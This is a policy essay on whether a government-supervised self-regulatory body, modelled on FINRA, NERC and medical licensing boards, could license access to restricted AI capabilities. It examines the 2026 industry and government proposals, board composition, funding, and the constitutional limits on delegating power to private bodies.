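# Supervised self-regulatory organizations as a model for licensing access to dangerous AI capabilities

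## What a supervised self-regulatory organization is, and what it would license

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body whose rules legally bind its members and whose acts a government agency, called the supervising agency, can approve, review or overturn. The SRO drafts the rules, inspects companies and punishes breaches. The supervising agency approves or rejects the rules and hears appeals. In the United States, bodies of this kind oversee stockbrokers, futures trading, the power grid and horse racing.

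In 2026 Google proposed an SRO for artificial intelligence, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a similar plan. These proposals are mostly about checking new models before release. In principle, an SRO could also decide which people and organizations may use AI abilities too dangerous to offer to everyone. AI companies now make those decisions themselves, and no such licensing body exists. Whether one could work depends a good deal on how closely it would resemble existing SROs, and it would differ considerably from them in at least one respect.

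### Between a voluntary code and a government regulator

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) describes self-regulatory organizations (SROs) as private nonprofits that are also "governmental deputies". This dual role goes back to 1934, when Congress let stock exchanges keep governing their own members, as they had long before any federal agency did, but placed them under the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* quotes the reasoning of John Dickinson, then Assistant Secretary of Commerce. He conceded that exchanges might regulate themselves less diligently than one would wish, but argued that direct government regulation on a wide scale would be so ineffective that the risk was worth taking.

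Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, identifies the defining features of the modern form: compulsory membership, industry funding, and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the SRO does. A voluntary code has no supervising agency, and companies that dislike its standards can stay out. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is an example. It coordinates work on risk among its members, but *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority or government oversight.

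Under direct regulation, officials write the rules and enforce them. US nuclear power combines this with self-regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the plants, and the industry also runs a self-regulatory body, which it set up after the Three Mile Island accident and which no agency supervises. A supervised SRO would merge the two arrangements by having the industry body do the daily work of regulation under the final authority of the state.

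### Brokers, power companies and doctors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private not-for-profit organization that regulates broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. It writes conduct rules, examines firms, and runs the qualification exams for people who sell securities. Sokobin (2026), in *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, counted 3,184 member firms in 2025 and 639,723 registered representatives, the individuals whom FINRA licenses to deal with the public. The SEC supervises FINRA, and a firm or person whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The U.S. Code requires FINRA's rules to provide for penalties that include censure, fines, suspension, expulsion of a firm, and a bar that keeps an individual from working for any member. In 2024, FINRA barred 182 people, suspended 354 and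 expelled four firms, according to its *Key Statistics*.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the companies that own, run or use the high-voltage grid, including how they keep trees away from transmission lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) *Reliability Explainer* traces NERC to a 1965 blackout that cut off power to more than 30 million people. Companies followed its standards voluntarily for over thirty years. After a far larger blackout in August 2003, Congress passed a law in 2005 that made reliability standards compulsory. FERC now has to approve a standard before it binds anyone, and it can order NERC to write one on a particular problem. Penalties can exceed $1 million per day for each violation. Every penalty goes to FERC before it takes effect, and according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, the agency may approve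 it, change it, send it back or open a case of its own.

Professional licensing boards resemble SROs because practitioners run them, but they are usually state bodies and so not SROs in the strict sense. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank hostile to the licensing system, counts more than 1,700 boards in *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* and finds that the law requires about 85 percent of them to have a practitioner majority. In medicine, a state statute creates the board and the governor usually appoints its members. Licensed physicians hold twelve of the fifteen seats on Florida's board, for instance, according to its page *The Board of Medicine*. Doctors' licence fees fund the boards, as the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* explains. A board can reprimand or fine a doctor, order more training, restrict a licence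 (for example, by removing the right to prescribe), suspend it or revoke it. If patients face immediate harm, a board can suspend a licence before finishing its investigation, according to the Federation's *About Physician Discipline*.

### What the licence would cover

A restricted capability is an AI ability, such as advanced cyber or biological work, that a developer withholds from general users because it could cause serious harm. Harmful and useful work often require the same ability. For example, a team defending a hospital network can check whether a newly found flaw is a real danger by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, but a criminal would want the same code. Writing an exploit used to take scarce skill and a fair amount of time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model took 31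 minutes to produce one for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

Biology has a similar problem. A laboratory designing a vaccine may need detailed help understanding how a virus enters cells or evades the immune system, and the same help could be useful to someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic has said that its most capable models can offer guidance in research biology beyond what people usually find online, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

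A developer that withheld these abilities from everybody would give up their benefits, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists as more secure critical software and faster work on new therapies. So developers give some users more access than others. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against risky requests, and offered Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the two as the same model apart from the limits on use. Axios reported that OpenAI likewise limits unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models to users it has vetted.

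Because the restrictions are in the safeguards and not in the underlying model, a developer can lift some or all of them for one customer without lifting them for others. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a plan to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber restrictions still on. A US medical licence is much less specific, since it covers the general practice of medicine whatever the doctor's specialty.

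An access licence would permit a named person or organization to use a particular restricted capability, subject to conditions. The licensing body would vet applicants by checking their identity, purpose, competence and safeguards, and those who pass would become licensees.

### Approving a model and approving a user

Whether a developer may release a model is a separate decision from whether a given person may use its restricted capabilities, though public debate tends to conflate the two. Either permission can be given without the other. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was available to approved users from April 2026 without a general release. Fable 5 was released generally, but most of its customers cannot use some of its abilities.

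The two decisions also rest on different evidence. Testers judge a model by evaluating what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. Judging an applicant means finding out who they are, why they want access, whether they know how to do the work, and whether their own security would keep the tool from being stolen, none of which model testing can show. The workloads differ too. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, so it would make few rulings on release, and each would matter a great deal. Rulings on users could easily run into the thousands, most of them routine, with renewals and staff changes to track.

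An episode in June 2026 suggests what happens when nobody can make the second decision reliably. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers, so a rule about who could use the models became, in practice, a ban on them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the full suspension to the difficulty of complying any other way. The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations.

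The same commentary argues that AI companies set the terms of access ad hoc, and asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. These questions are about users, whereas most of the 2026 proposals for an AI SRO, including both of Thomas's essays, are about testing models before deployment, auditing developers, and penalizing them for releasing models too soon. Some of these measures might carry over to licensing users. But a body could be excellent at testing models and still be a poor judge of people, so arguments for having an SRO oversee models do not automatically support having it license users.

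### Members and licensees

FINRA judges people on a very large scale and looks like the obvious precedent, but the people it licenses work for its members. These member brokerage firms help choose FINRA's board and employ the representatives who take its exams. The firms need licensed representatives to do business, and FINRA's rules require firms to supervise them. Representatives have little power over FINRA themselves, but their employers have a vote and a reason to care how FINRA treats them.

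An AI licensing body would have developers as its members and would license their customers. A hospital's security team or a university virology laboratory would need the body's permission to use a product it buys from a member, but would have no vote in the body. The members would not reliably represent applicants' interests either. A developer may favour easy approval because it wants the sale, or prefer to refuse unusual applicants because it fears the scandal if a customer misuses the model. Some applicants will also be awkward for a developer because they are building a competing product or because they research faults in the developer's own.

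The purpose also differs. FINRA exists in large part to protect its members' customers, who are investors, from its members, who are brokers. An AI licensing body would protect the public from some of its members' customers. The statute behind FINRA only partly fits that task. It says that an association's rules must not be designed to permit unfair discrimination between customers, but an AI licensing body's whole job would be to distinguish between customers, so whether its rules complied would depend on how "unfair" is interpreted. More helpfully, the statute also requires a fair procedure when the association limits any person's access to services that a member offers, whether or not that person is a member.

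An SRO can give its members' customers a say in its decisions. The FINRA statute reserves at least one director's seat for someone who represents investors and the companies that issue securities. NERC goes further by dividing the voters on its standards into ten segments, two of which are for large and small users of electricity. Industrial customers can vote, though household consumers cannot. However, these users vote on duties that fall mainly on their suppliers, and NERC does not decide whether they may have electricity. Medical boards do decide who gets a license, but most of their members belong to the same profession as the licensees. An AI body built on the FINRA pattern would neither let customers vote on standards nor have licensees judged mostly by their peers, unless someone wrote those arrangements into its rules.

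An SRO's rules bind its members, and licensees would not be members. The simplest rule would require each developer to withhold a restricted capability from anyone without a valid licence. If the SRO withdrew a licence, every member would have to cut that user off. The SRO could not expel the user from a profession, as FINRA in effect can, and it could fine a licensee only if the licence terms or a separate law allowed it.

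### The case for the hybrid, and two worries

One argument for giving this work to an SRO is that it can get the experts it needs. The people who best understand what a model can do mostly work for the companies that build it, and an industry body can borrow them or pay enough to hire them. An SRO can also revise its criteria as restricted capabilities change with each new model, without waiting for Congress or a full government rule-making.

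Third, industry fees would pay for the vetting, so the budget would not depend on annual votes in Congress. A supervised body would also be more accountable to the public than the present arrangement, in which each company decides alone, because it would have to publish its rules, an agency could overturn its decisions, and a court could review the agency. None of this strictly requires an SRO. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same pay scales, funding and speed, but argues that it has never done so, while it has repeatedly combined those features in SROs.

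The oldest worry about such bodies is capture, in which a regulator's decisions steadily shift from serving the public interest to serving the industry it regulates. Members of a licensing body might approve customers who spend a lot with little scrutiny, or they might write seemingly neutral criteria that exclude rivals and critics.

The other worry is weak enforcement. A body that depends on its members for money and staff may hesitate to punish them, and the most serious breach in a licensing system would often be a member developer selling a restricted capability to someone without a licence. FINRA can expel a small brokerage and still have more than three thousand members, but a body with a dozen members would have to act against one of the few companies that fund it.

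## Who would govern and pay for an AI body

Nearly all the plans for an AI SRO that appeared in 2026 borrow from FINRA, but they differ on who must join, who sits on the board, who pays, and whether a government agency supervises the SRO. They focus on the release of models, so a body that licensed users would need a different board and probably a different source of money.

### How the idea moved in 2026

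Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published his first proposal on 29 April. Under it, Congress would create a new supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organization (SRO). Each member company would get a seat on the SRO's board, and the AI labs would pay for the SRO through fees.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed much the same structure in June under a new name, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). A FARO would verify developers' safety and security practices before they launched a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market). Professional audit firms would inspect the developers every year. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervising agencies but did not choose one.

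Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, set out his own version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later they would have to pass the body's tests before deploying a model in the United States. He wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive among the plan's supporters and quotes two of Hassabis's rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, calling it thoughtful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

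Within days Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The administration had not published the plan, and the Bloomberg story, carried in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), leaves open how the body would raise money, what tests it would run and what the SEC would do. Thomas thinks the SEC is a poor fit because, despite its long experience with SROs, it lacks the expertise and the clearance arrangements to judge cyber or biological threats. His more detailed design, published on 30 July, would build the supervising agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit with expertise in testing models. But Kahn reported that CAISI's director had just resigned after about three months.

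The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft had too little support inside the administration, while *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

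OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they meant to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. 李 adds that the planners had not settled who could join or whether SAFA would test models itself. Possible leaders included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

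SAFA would not be a supervised SRO, even if it copied the rest of FINRA, because no agency would supervise it. Its standards would also be voluntary, according to now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and there was no public sign of a launch by early December.

In late September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

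The accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that no deadline requires the auditors to finish. The accord is further from an SRO than SAFA is, because it sets up no industry body to write common rules.

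### Who would have to join

Every brokerage firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA, whatever its size. NERC's standards generally apply only to equipment that runs at 100 kilovolts or more, though there is a procedure for adding or exempting particular facilities. A company that owns such equipment must obey the standards even if it has not joined NERC.

Thomas's July design is closer to NERC's. Membership would extend to any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Only a handful of models on the market met that threshold at the time. The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do, so Thomas would have the supervising agency replace the threshold with a test of capability. He would not let the SRO change the threshold itself, because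 membership determines who bears compliance costs and who votes, and established companies would set the threshold to suit themselves. A company that had plainly arranged its affairs to stay under the threshold could also be designated for membership, case by case.

Google also accepts 10^26 operations as a placeholder, but would let either a federal standards institute or the FARO write the capability test that replaces it. Hassabis would skip the placeholder. The body he proposes would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier. Benchmarks probably track danger better than a count of operations, but Thomas's position on who should set them is stronger.

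Neither kind of threshold is quite right for licensing users, because even a fairly modest model can have a restricted capability. In the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Walker (2026) discuss the weakness of counting operations, and Walker, Google's president of global affairs, observes that smaller models keep getting more capable. Kahn reported that in July Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model from its cheaper line, to governments and trusted partners. Every company that offers a restricted capability would therefore have to check licences. An AI body could require this even if only the largest developers had votes, provided it separated membership from the duty to comply, as NERC does.

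### Who would sit on the board

FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 industry governors in July 2026, by Thomas's count. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member of the industry, and an industry governor must have a recent or current association with one. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, voting in classes by size so that the largest firms cannot take every seat.

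NERC's board has no industry seats. The 2005 law that made its standards compulsory requires NERC to be independent of the grid's owners, operators and users, but also to give them fair representation in choosing the board. To do both, a committee of representatives from the different kinds of member elects trustees who have no ties to the companies they oversee.

Thomas mostly follows FINRA. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. He abandoned his April idea of a seat for every company, partly because a firm could use its seat to push for rules that hurt its rivals, and partly because adding enough independent governors to outnumber the companies' governors would make the board too large. Members would elect the industry governors instead, although each founding company might keep a seat during a transition. Terms would be staggered and longer than four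 years, and only the board could remove a governor. Thomas considers this last rule important because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The agency above the SRO would therefore be under political control, so any independence would have to come from the SRO's board.

Elections would achieve less in AI than in brokerage. More than 3,000 firms choose among candidates for FINRA's industry seats, but if a dozen AI developers filled ten seats, nearly every developer would have one even without an election. Thomas's change would matter more on a smaller board, with perhaps five industry governors and seven or eight independent ones.

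His method of choosing independent governors is more unusual. A nominating committee with an independent majority would nominate candidates, and each would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the winner. On a board of FINRA's size with one independent seat vacant, a candidate would need six of the ten industry votes and six of the eleven independent ones. Any five industry governors could therefore block a candidate critical of developers, although the industry governors could not elect a sympathetic one without independent support.

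Thomas accepts some of this, because he wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but he sets no rule for a deadlock. If the industry side left two independent seats empty, the independents' 12 to 10 majority would become a tie. The law could let the supervising agency fill any seat that stayed vacant for, say, six months, though that would give politicians a way to influence appointments.

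The other plans are vaguer. Google promises both independent directors and industry representatives, and Hassabis adds leading technical experts and people from the open-source community. Thomas doubts that governors need to be eminent scientists, because technical staff would draft the rules. He would look for judgement and skill at adversarial oversight, and compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* against relying on the number of public seats, because public governors can acquire conflicts of interest that gradually shift the board's priorities.

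### Staff and budget

Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion. NERC passes its costs on to electricity users. The companies that supply those users pay roughly in proportion to the electricity they deliver, and FERC approves NERC's budget each year.

Salaries would be a large expense for an AI body. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer, so a hundred of them would cost $100 million before the body had paid for any computing. If a dozen developers split the body's costs equally, each would pay about 8 percent, while the average FINRA member supplies about 0.03 percent of FINRA's budget. An AI body would therefore find it hard to ignore a developer that threatened to withhold its share.

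In April, Thomas wanted the labs to pay. By July he preferred a levy on compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power AI runs on, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would also cover foreign models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whenever they ran on American infrastructure. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate as a percentage of compute spending. The SRO would propose its own budget within those limits, and the supervising agency would approve it.

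This resembles NERC's system, and Thomas expects it to dilute the influence of any one developer. The dilution may be smaller than it looks, because Google is both a major cloud provider and a developer, and would presumably collect and pay a good part of the levy.

Google and Hassabis both expect industry to provide most or all of the money but give no formula. Nguyen and colleagues think AI companies could fund shared testing equipment, but that only neutral sources should fund the most sensitive part of the work, deciding what counts as safe. They compare industry funding for that part to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, in which the companies that issued securities paid for the ratings.

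Thomas proposes full-time staff who report to the board. People on loan from developers would serve on the technical committees that draft rules. Developers would also designate safety officers, who would form a standing committee with direct access to the board, modelled on a NERC committee of industry experts. The SRO could require these officers to hold a licence before they signed off on a safety evaluation. The licence would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer. Neither Google nor Hassabis proposes a licence for individuals. Thomas's licence, like FINRA's for brokers, would go to members' employees.

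### What the plans would do about users

None of the published plans would have the new body decide who may use a restricted capability, though several include provisions that could be mistaken for this.

| Plan | Nearest thing to vetting users | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | None | Developers and their models only |
| Google, June | Early access for national security agencies to some models with advanced cyber capabilities | Separate government programmes, which the FARO would not replace |
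| Hassabis, July | "Vetting key personnel" | The labs' own staff |
| Bessent, July | Unknown, as the text is not public | The account in Claims Journal concerns the vetting of models |
| Thomas, July | Licences for safety officers, and a promise from companies deploying open-weight models that they have not weakened the safeguards | Developers' employees and deploying companies, not their customers |
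| SAFA, September | Accreditation of auditors | People who inspect developers; 李 reports no role in approving users |
| White House accord, dates of December | Technical safety controls | Each company's own systems; the commitments Stan lists do not mention users |

The designers had reason to leave users out, since Washington's alarm in 2026 was over the release of particular models. But as a result, they set up their boards and budgets to oversee a few large companies. Unlike most applicants for an access licence, those companies would all have a vote or at least expensive lawyers.

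### Seats for people outside the membership

The body's licensing mistakes would mostly harm security researchers and biologists if it wrongly refused a licence, and the public if it wrongly granted one. Nguyen and colleagues come closest to giving these groups a say by proposing to reserve seats for public-interest organizations and allied governments, although their aim is to make model testing credible.

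Thomas's independent governors are not an adequate substitute. FINRA's definition of independence excludes anyone with a material business relationship with a member. A working virologist or security researcher may well be a developer's customer, so a strict reading could exclude many of the people who understand why someone would need the tool. A better definition would admit people who buy a model on ordinary terms and exclude those who accept a developer's grants, consulting fees or free access.

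Developers also should not be able to veto these governors. Under Thomas's voting rule, a researcher who had published embarrassing flaws in a member's model would need the support of most industry governors. Scientific societies and security associations could choose the researchers directly, and the supervising agency could appoint people to represent the public.

The split of seats among outsiders also matters. Suppose a board of 13 had five seats for developers, two for security researchers, two for biologists and four for the public. Developers want to sell access and researchers want to have it, so on many questions they could together outvote the public by nine to four. To prevent this, the body could give the public a majority of seats, or bar the board from loosening the criteria for a licence unless most of the public governors agree.

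Researchers on the board would also be setting the terms of their own access, and sometimes of a competitor's, so they would have to stay out of individual cases. NERC avoids much of this difficulty because its trustees represent no constituency, though the affected groups help choose them and vote on the standards. This is probably the better model for a licensing body, provided that researchers and the public have real weight in those votes. Independent trustees may know little about how a virology laboratory works, but a committee of researchers could advise them, with the same direct access to the board that Thomas would give safety officers.

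### Paying for vetting without rewarding approvals

An AI body could fund vetting by charging licensees, as medical boards do. That would give it an incentive to approve applicants, because a licensee pays again at every renewal and a rejected applicant does not. Charging every applicant, whatever the outcome, would weaken that incentive without removing it. It could also deter university laboratories and researchers working alone, even if a bank would hardly notice the fee.

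A levy on compute avoids both difficulties. The revenue would depend on how much computing the whole economy bought, and licensees would account for a small part of that. The levy would need some adjustment, though, because applications could surge whenever a new model came out, while overseeing a dozen developers is fairly predictable work. If the budget could not grow, staff would have to rush their checks or let a queue build, and a researcher who waits a year for an answer is not much better off than one who is refused. The law could tie part of the budget to the number of applications received, counted before anyone decides them. The supervising agency would have to audit the count, because the body would gain from soliciting applications or splitting one into several.

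An AI body would need a similar rule for its fines. Thomas mentions complaints that FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the money it collects in fines, and suggests that a new statute could deal with this. The simplest answer would be to send the AI body's fines to the Treasury.

The staff would also differ from those in Thomas's design. Checking an applicant's identity, laboratory practices and computer security takes skill, but relatively little of this work requires engineers paid $1 million a year. People on loan from developers should not handle applications, since an application could reveal the plans of their employer's competitors or critics.

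## How a private body gets legal power, and who can overrule it

A private body can bind companies that never agreed to its rules only if Congress passes a law saying so. The Constitution also requires the government to keep control of the body, and federal courts disagree about how much control is enough. An AI licensing body might therefore need a government agency to confirm each rejection of an applicant before it takes effect.

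### How FINRA's rules come to bind a broker

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges to govern their own members but did little about brokers who traded elsewhere. In 1938 the Maloney Act let those brokers form associations and register them with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year and became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

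Joining was optional at first, but staying out was expensive because the Act let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy.

The SEC began as a distant supervisor. In an essay on the proposals for an AI FINRA, the Cato Institute quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, who compared the government's power to a shotgun kept "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". He hoped the government would never have to fire it. But the industry's self-policing had gaps, and in 1975 Congress made many more SRO rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change SRO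 rules and to enforce the law directly. Cato calls this shift federalization, meaning that the private body survives and does most of the daily work while the agency increasingly decides the rules.

Brokers have to obey FINRA because Congress requires them to join it. FINRA drafts each rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with the Exchange Act. Some rules, such as changes to fees, take effect on filing. The SEC can later cancel, add to or delete from any FINRA rule, and on appeal it can uphold, reduce or cancel a penalty FINRA has imposed. It can also enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove FINRA's directors, or revoke FINRA's registration.

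### How NERC's standards come to bind a power company

For the grid, Congress had a regulator choose the private body instead of naming one in the statute. Under Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the 2005 provision that made reliability standards compulsory, FERC certifies a single "electric reliability organization" to write and enforce them. FERC chose NERC in 2006 and reassesses it every five years.

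NERC files each proposed standard with FERC, which may approve it after finding it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory, and in the public interest. That test is broader than the SEC's, since FERC can reject a lawful standard because it is unwise. But FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, and it cannot rewrite a standard. If it dislikes any part, it can only send the standard back. The same limit applies when FERC orders a standard on a particular problem, because NERC still drafts it and puts it to an industry vote.

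Section 215 gives FERC more control over penalties. A penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC reports it to FERC, and FERC can also fine a power company without waiting for NERC.

A NERC-style arrangement would suit an AI licensing body in ordinary times, because it would leave the technical work to people who understand it. It would work badly if a new model suddenly made an existing licence condition unsafe. Congress addressed a similar problem with the grid in 2015 by letting the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders when the president declares a grid security emergency. An AI statute would need a comparable emergency power.

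### From coal prices to phone subsidies

The private nondelegation doctrine, which comes largely from two cases about coal, is the constitutional rule that private bodies may exercise regulatory power only under government authority and supervision.

A 1935 statute let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, set binding maximum working hours for the whole industry without any official's approval. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", partly because those setting the rule could have interests opposed to those of the people who had to follow it.

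Congress tried again with a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), a US government filing to the Supreme Court, attributes the different result to the commission's control, since the boards worked under the commission and the commission itself determined the prices.

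The Court applied the same reasoning in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private nonprofit corporation helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a communications subsidy programme. The corporation must follow the FCC's rules, and anyone it wrongs can ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh. The Court found that the FCC was in charge, even though under those rules the corporation's financial projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days.

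*Carter Coal* would rule out a body in which AI developers voted on who could use a restricted capability and no official could overrule them. Some applicants will be the developers' competitors, which makes such a body more like the one in *Carter Coal*. *Adkins* would allow developers to propose licensing criteria to an agency that could change them. FERC has slightly less control over NERC than the agency had in *Adkins*, because FERC cannot modify a standard, but its freedom to reject one on policy grounds probably makes up for that. None of these cases settles who may apply the criteria to a named person.

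### The horse-racing cases

Horse racing provides the fullest modern test of that question. In 2020 Congress used FINRA as the model for a new scheme, in which a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes and enforces rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. The law requires owners, trainers and jockeys to register with the Authority and obey its rules. In some ways they are closer to AI licensees than FINRA's member firms are.

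The first dispute was about writing rules. The original law required the FTC to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, and gave it no power to change one afterwards. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this gave the FTC too little control. Congress quickly amended the law to let the FTC cancel, add to and modify the Authority's rules, using nearly the same wording as the law that gives the SEC power over FINRA's rules. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended version, the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits, have accepted it.

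The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's ruling against the Authority's enforcement powers and told that court to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority*. The Supreme Court also sent back the Sixth and Eighth Circuit cases. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC can control investigations by writing rules for them and can decide any disciplinary case afresh. The Eighth Circuit had also upheld the law in 2024 but had not issued a new opinion by July 2026.

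The Fifth Circuit again reached the opposite conclusion on 11 June 2026. TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA* quotes the court's complaint that the law allows agency oversight "only after the enforcement process is over and done with". By then the Authority may already have searched a stable or suspended a trainer. The court also found the FTC weaker than the SEC, for the reasons in the last two rows of this table, and noted that the SEC can remove FINRA's directors.

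| Power | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | FTC over the racing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a rule before it binds | Yes, with exceptions such as fees | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite a rule | Yes | No, but it can order NERC to draft one | Yes, since 2022 |
| Review a penalty | Yes | Yes, with notice before it takes effect | Yes, afresh |
| Enforce the rules itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withdraw the body's legal status | Yes | Yes | No |

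The Authority and the government both asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, and the petitions were pending in September 2026. Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the Court's docket, estimated a 62 percent chance that the Court would take the government's case, compared with about 4 percent for an ordinary petition. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its ruling, so the Authority still operates in Texas and Mississippi, but Louisiana has separately barred it.

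The government bases its argument on the example of the Authority's limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse, which the Authority can enforce by watching a video of the race. If the jockey appeals, an FTC judge can watch the same video and reach a different decision. Sauer and colleagues conclude that the Authority has in effect made a recommendation. I find this persuasive for the penalty, but it does not address the Fifth Circuit's concern about searches and subpoenas, which no later decision can undo.

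### Expelling a broker

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned the securities scheme, where the SEC's powers are strongest. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through an expedited process, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the merits. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was probably unconstitutional. A firm outside FINRA cannot do most kinds of brokerage business, so Alpine might have gone out of business before the SEC reviewed its case.

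The ruling was narrow. It came early in the lawsuit and let FINRA continue its proceedings against Alpine as long as any expulsion waited for SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. FINRA changed its rules in response to the ruling, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner. FINRA therefore survives, but it cannot count on being able to put a firm out of business before the SEC reviews its case.

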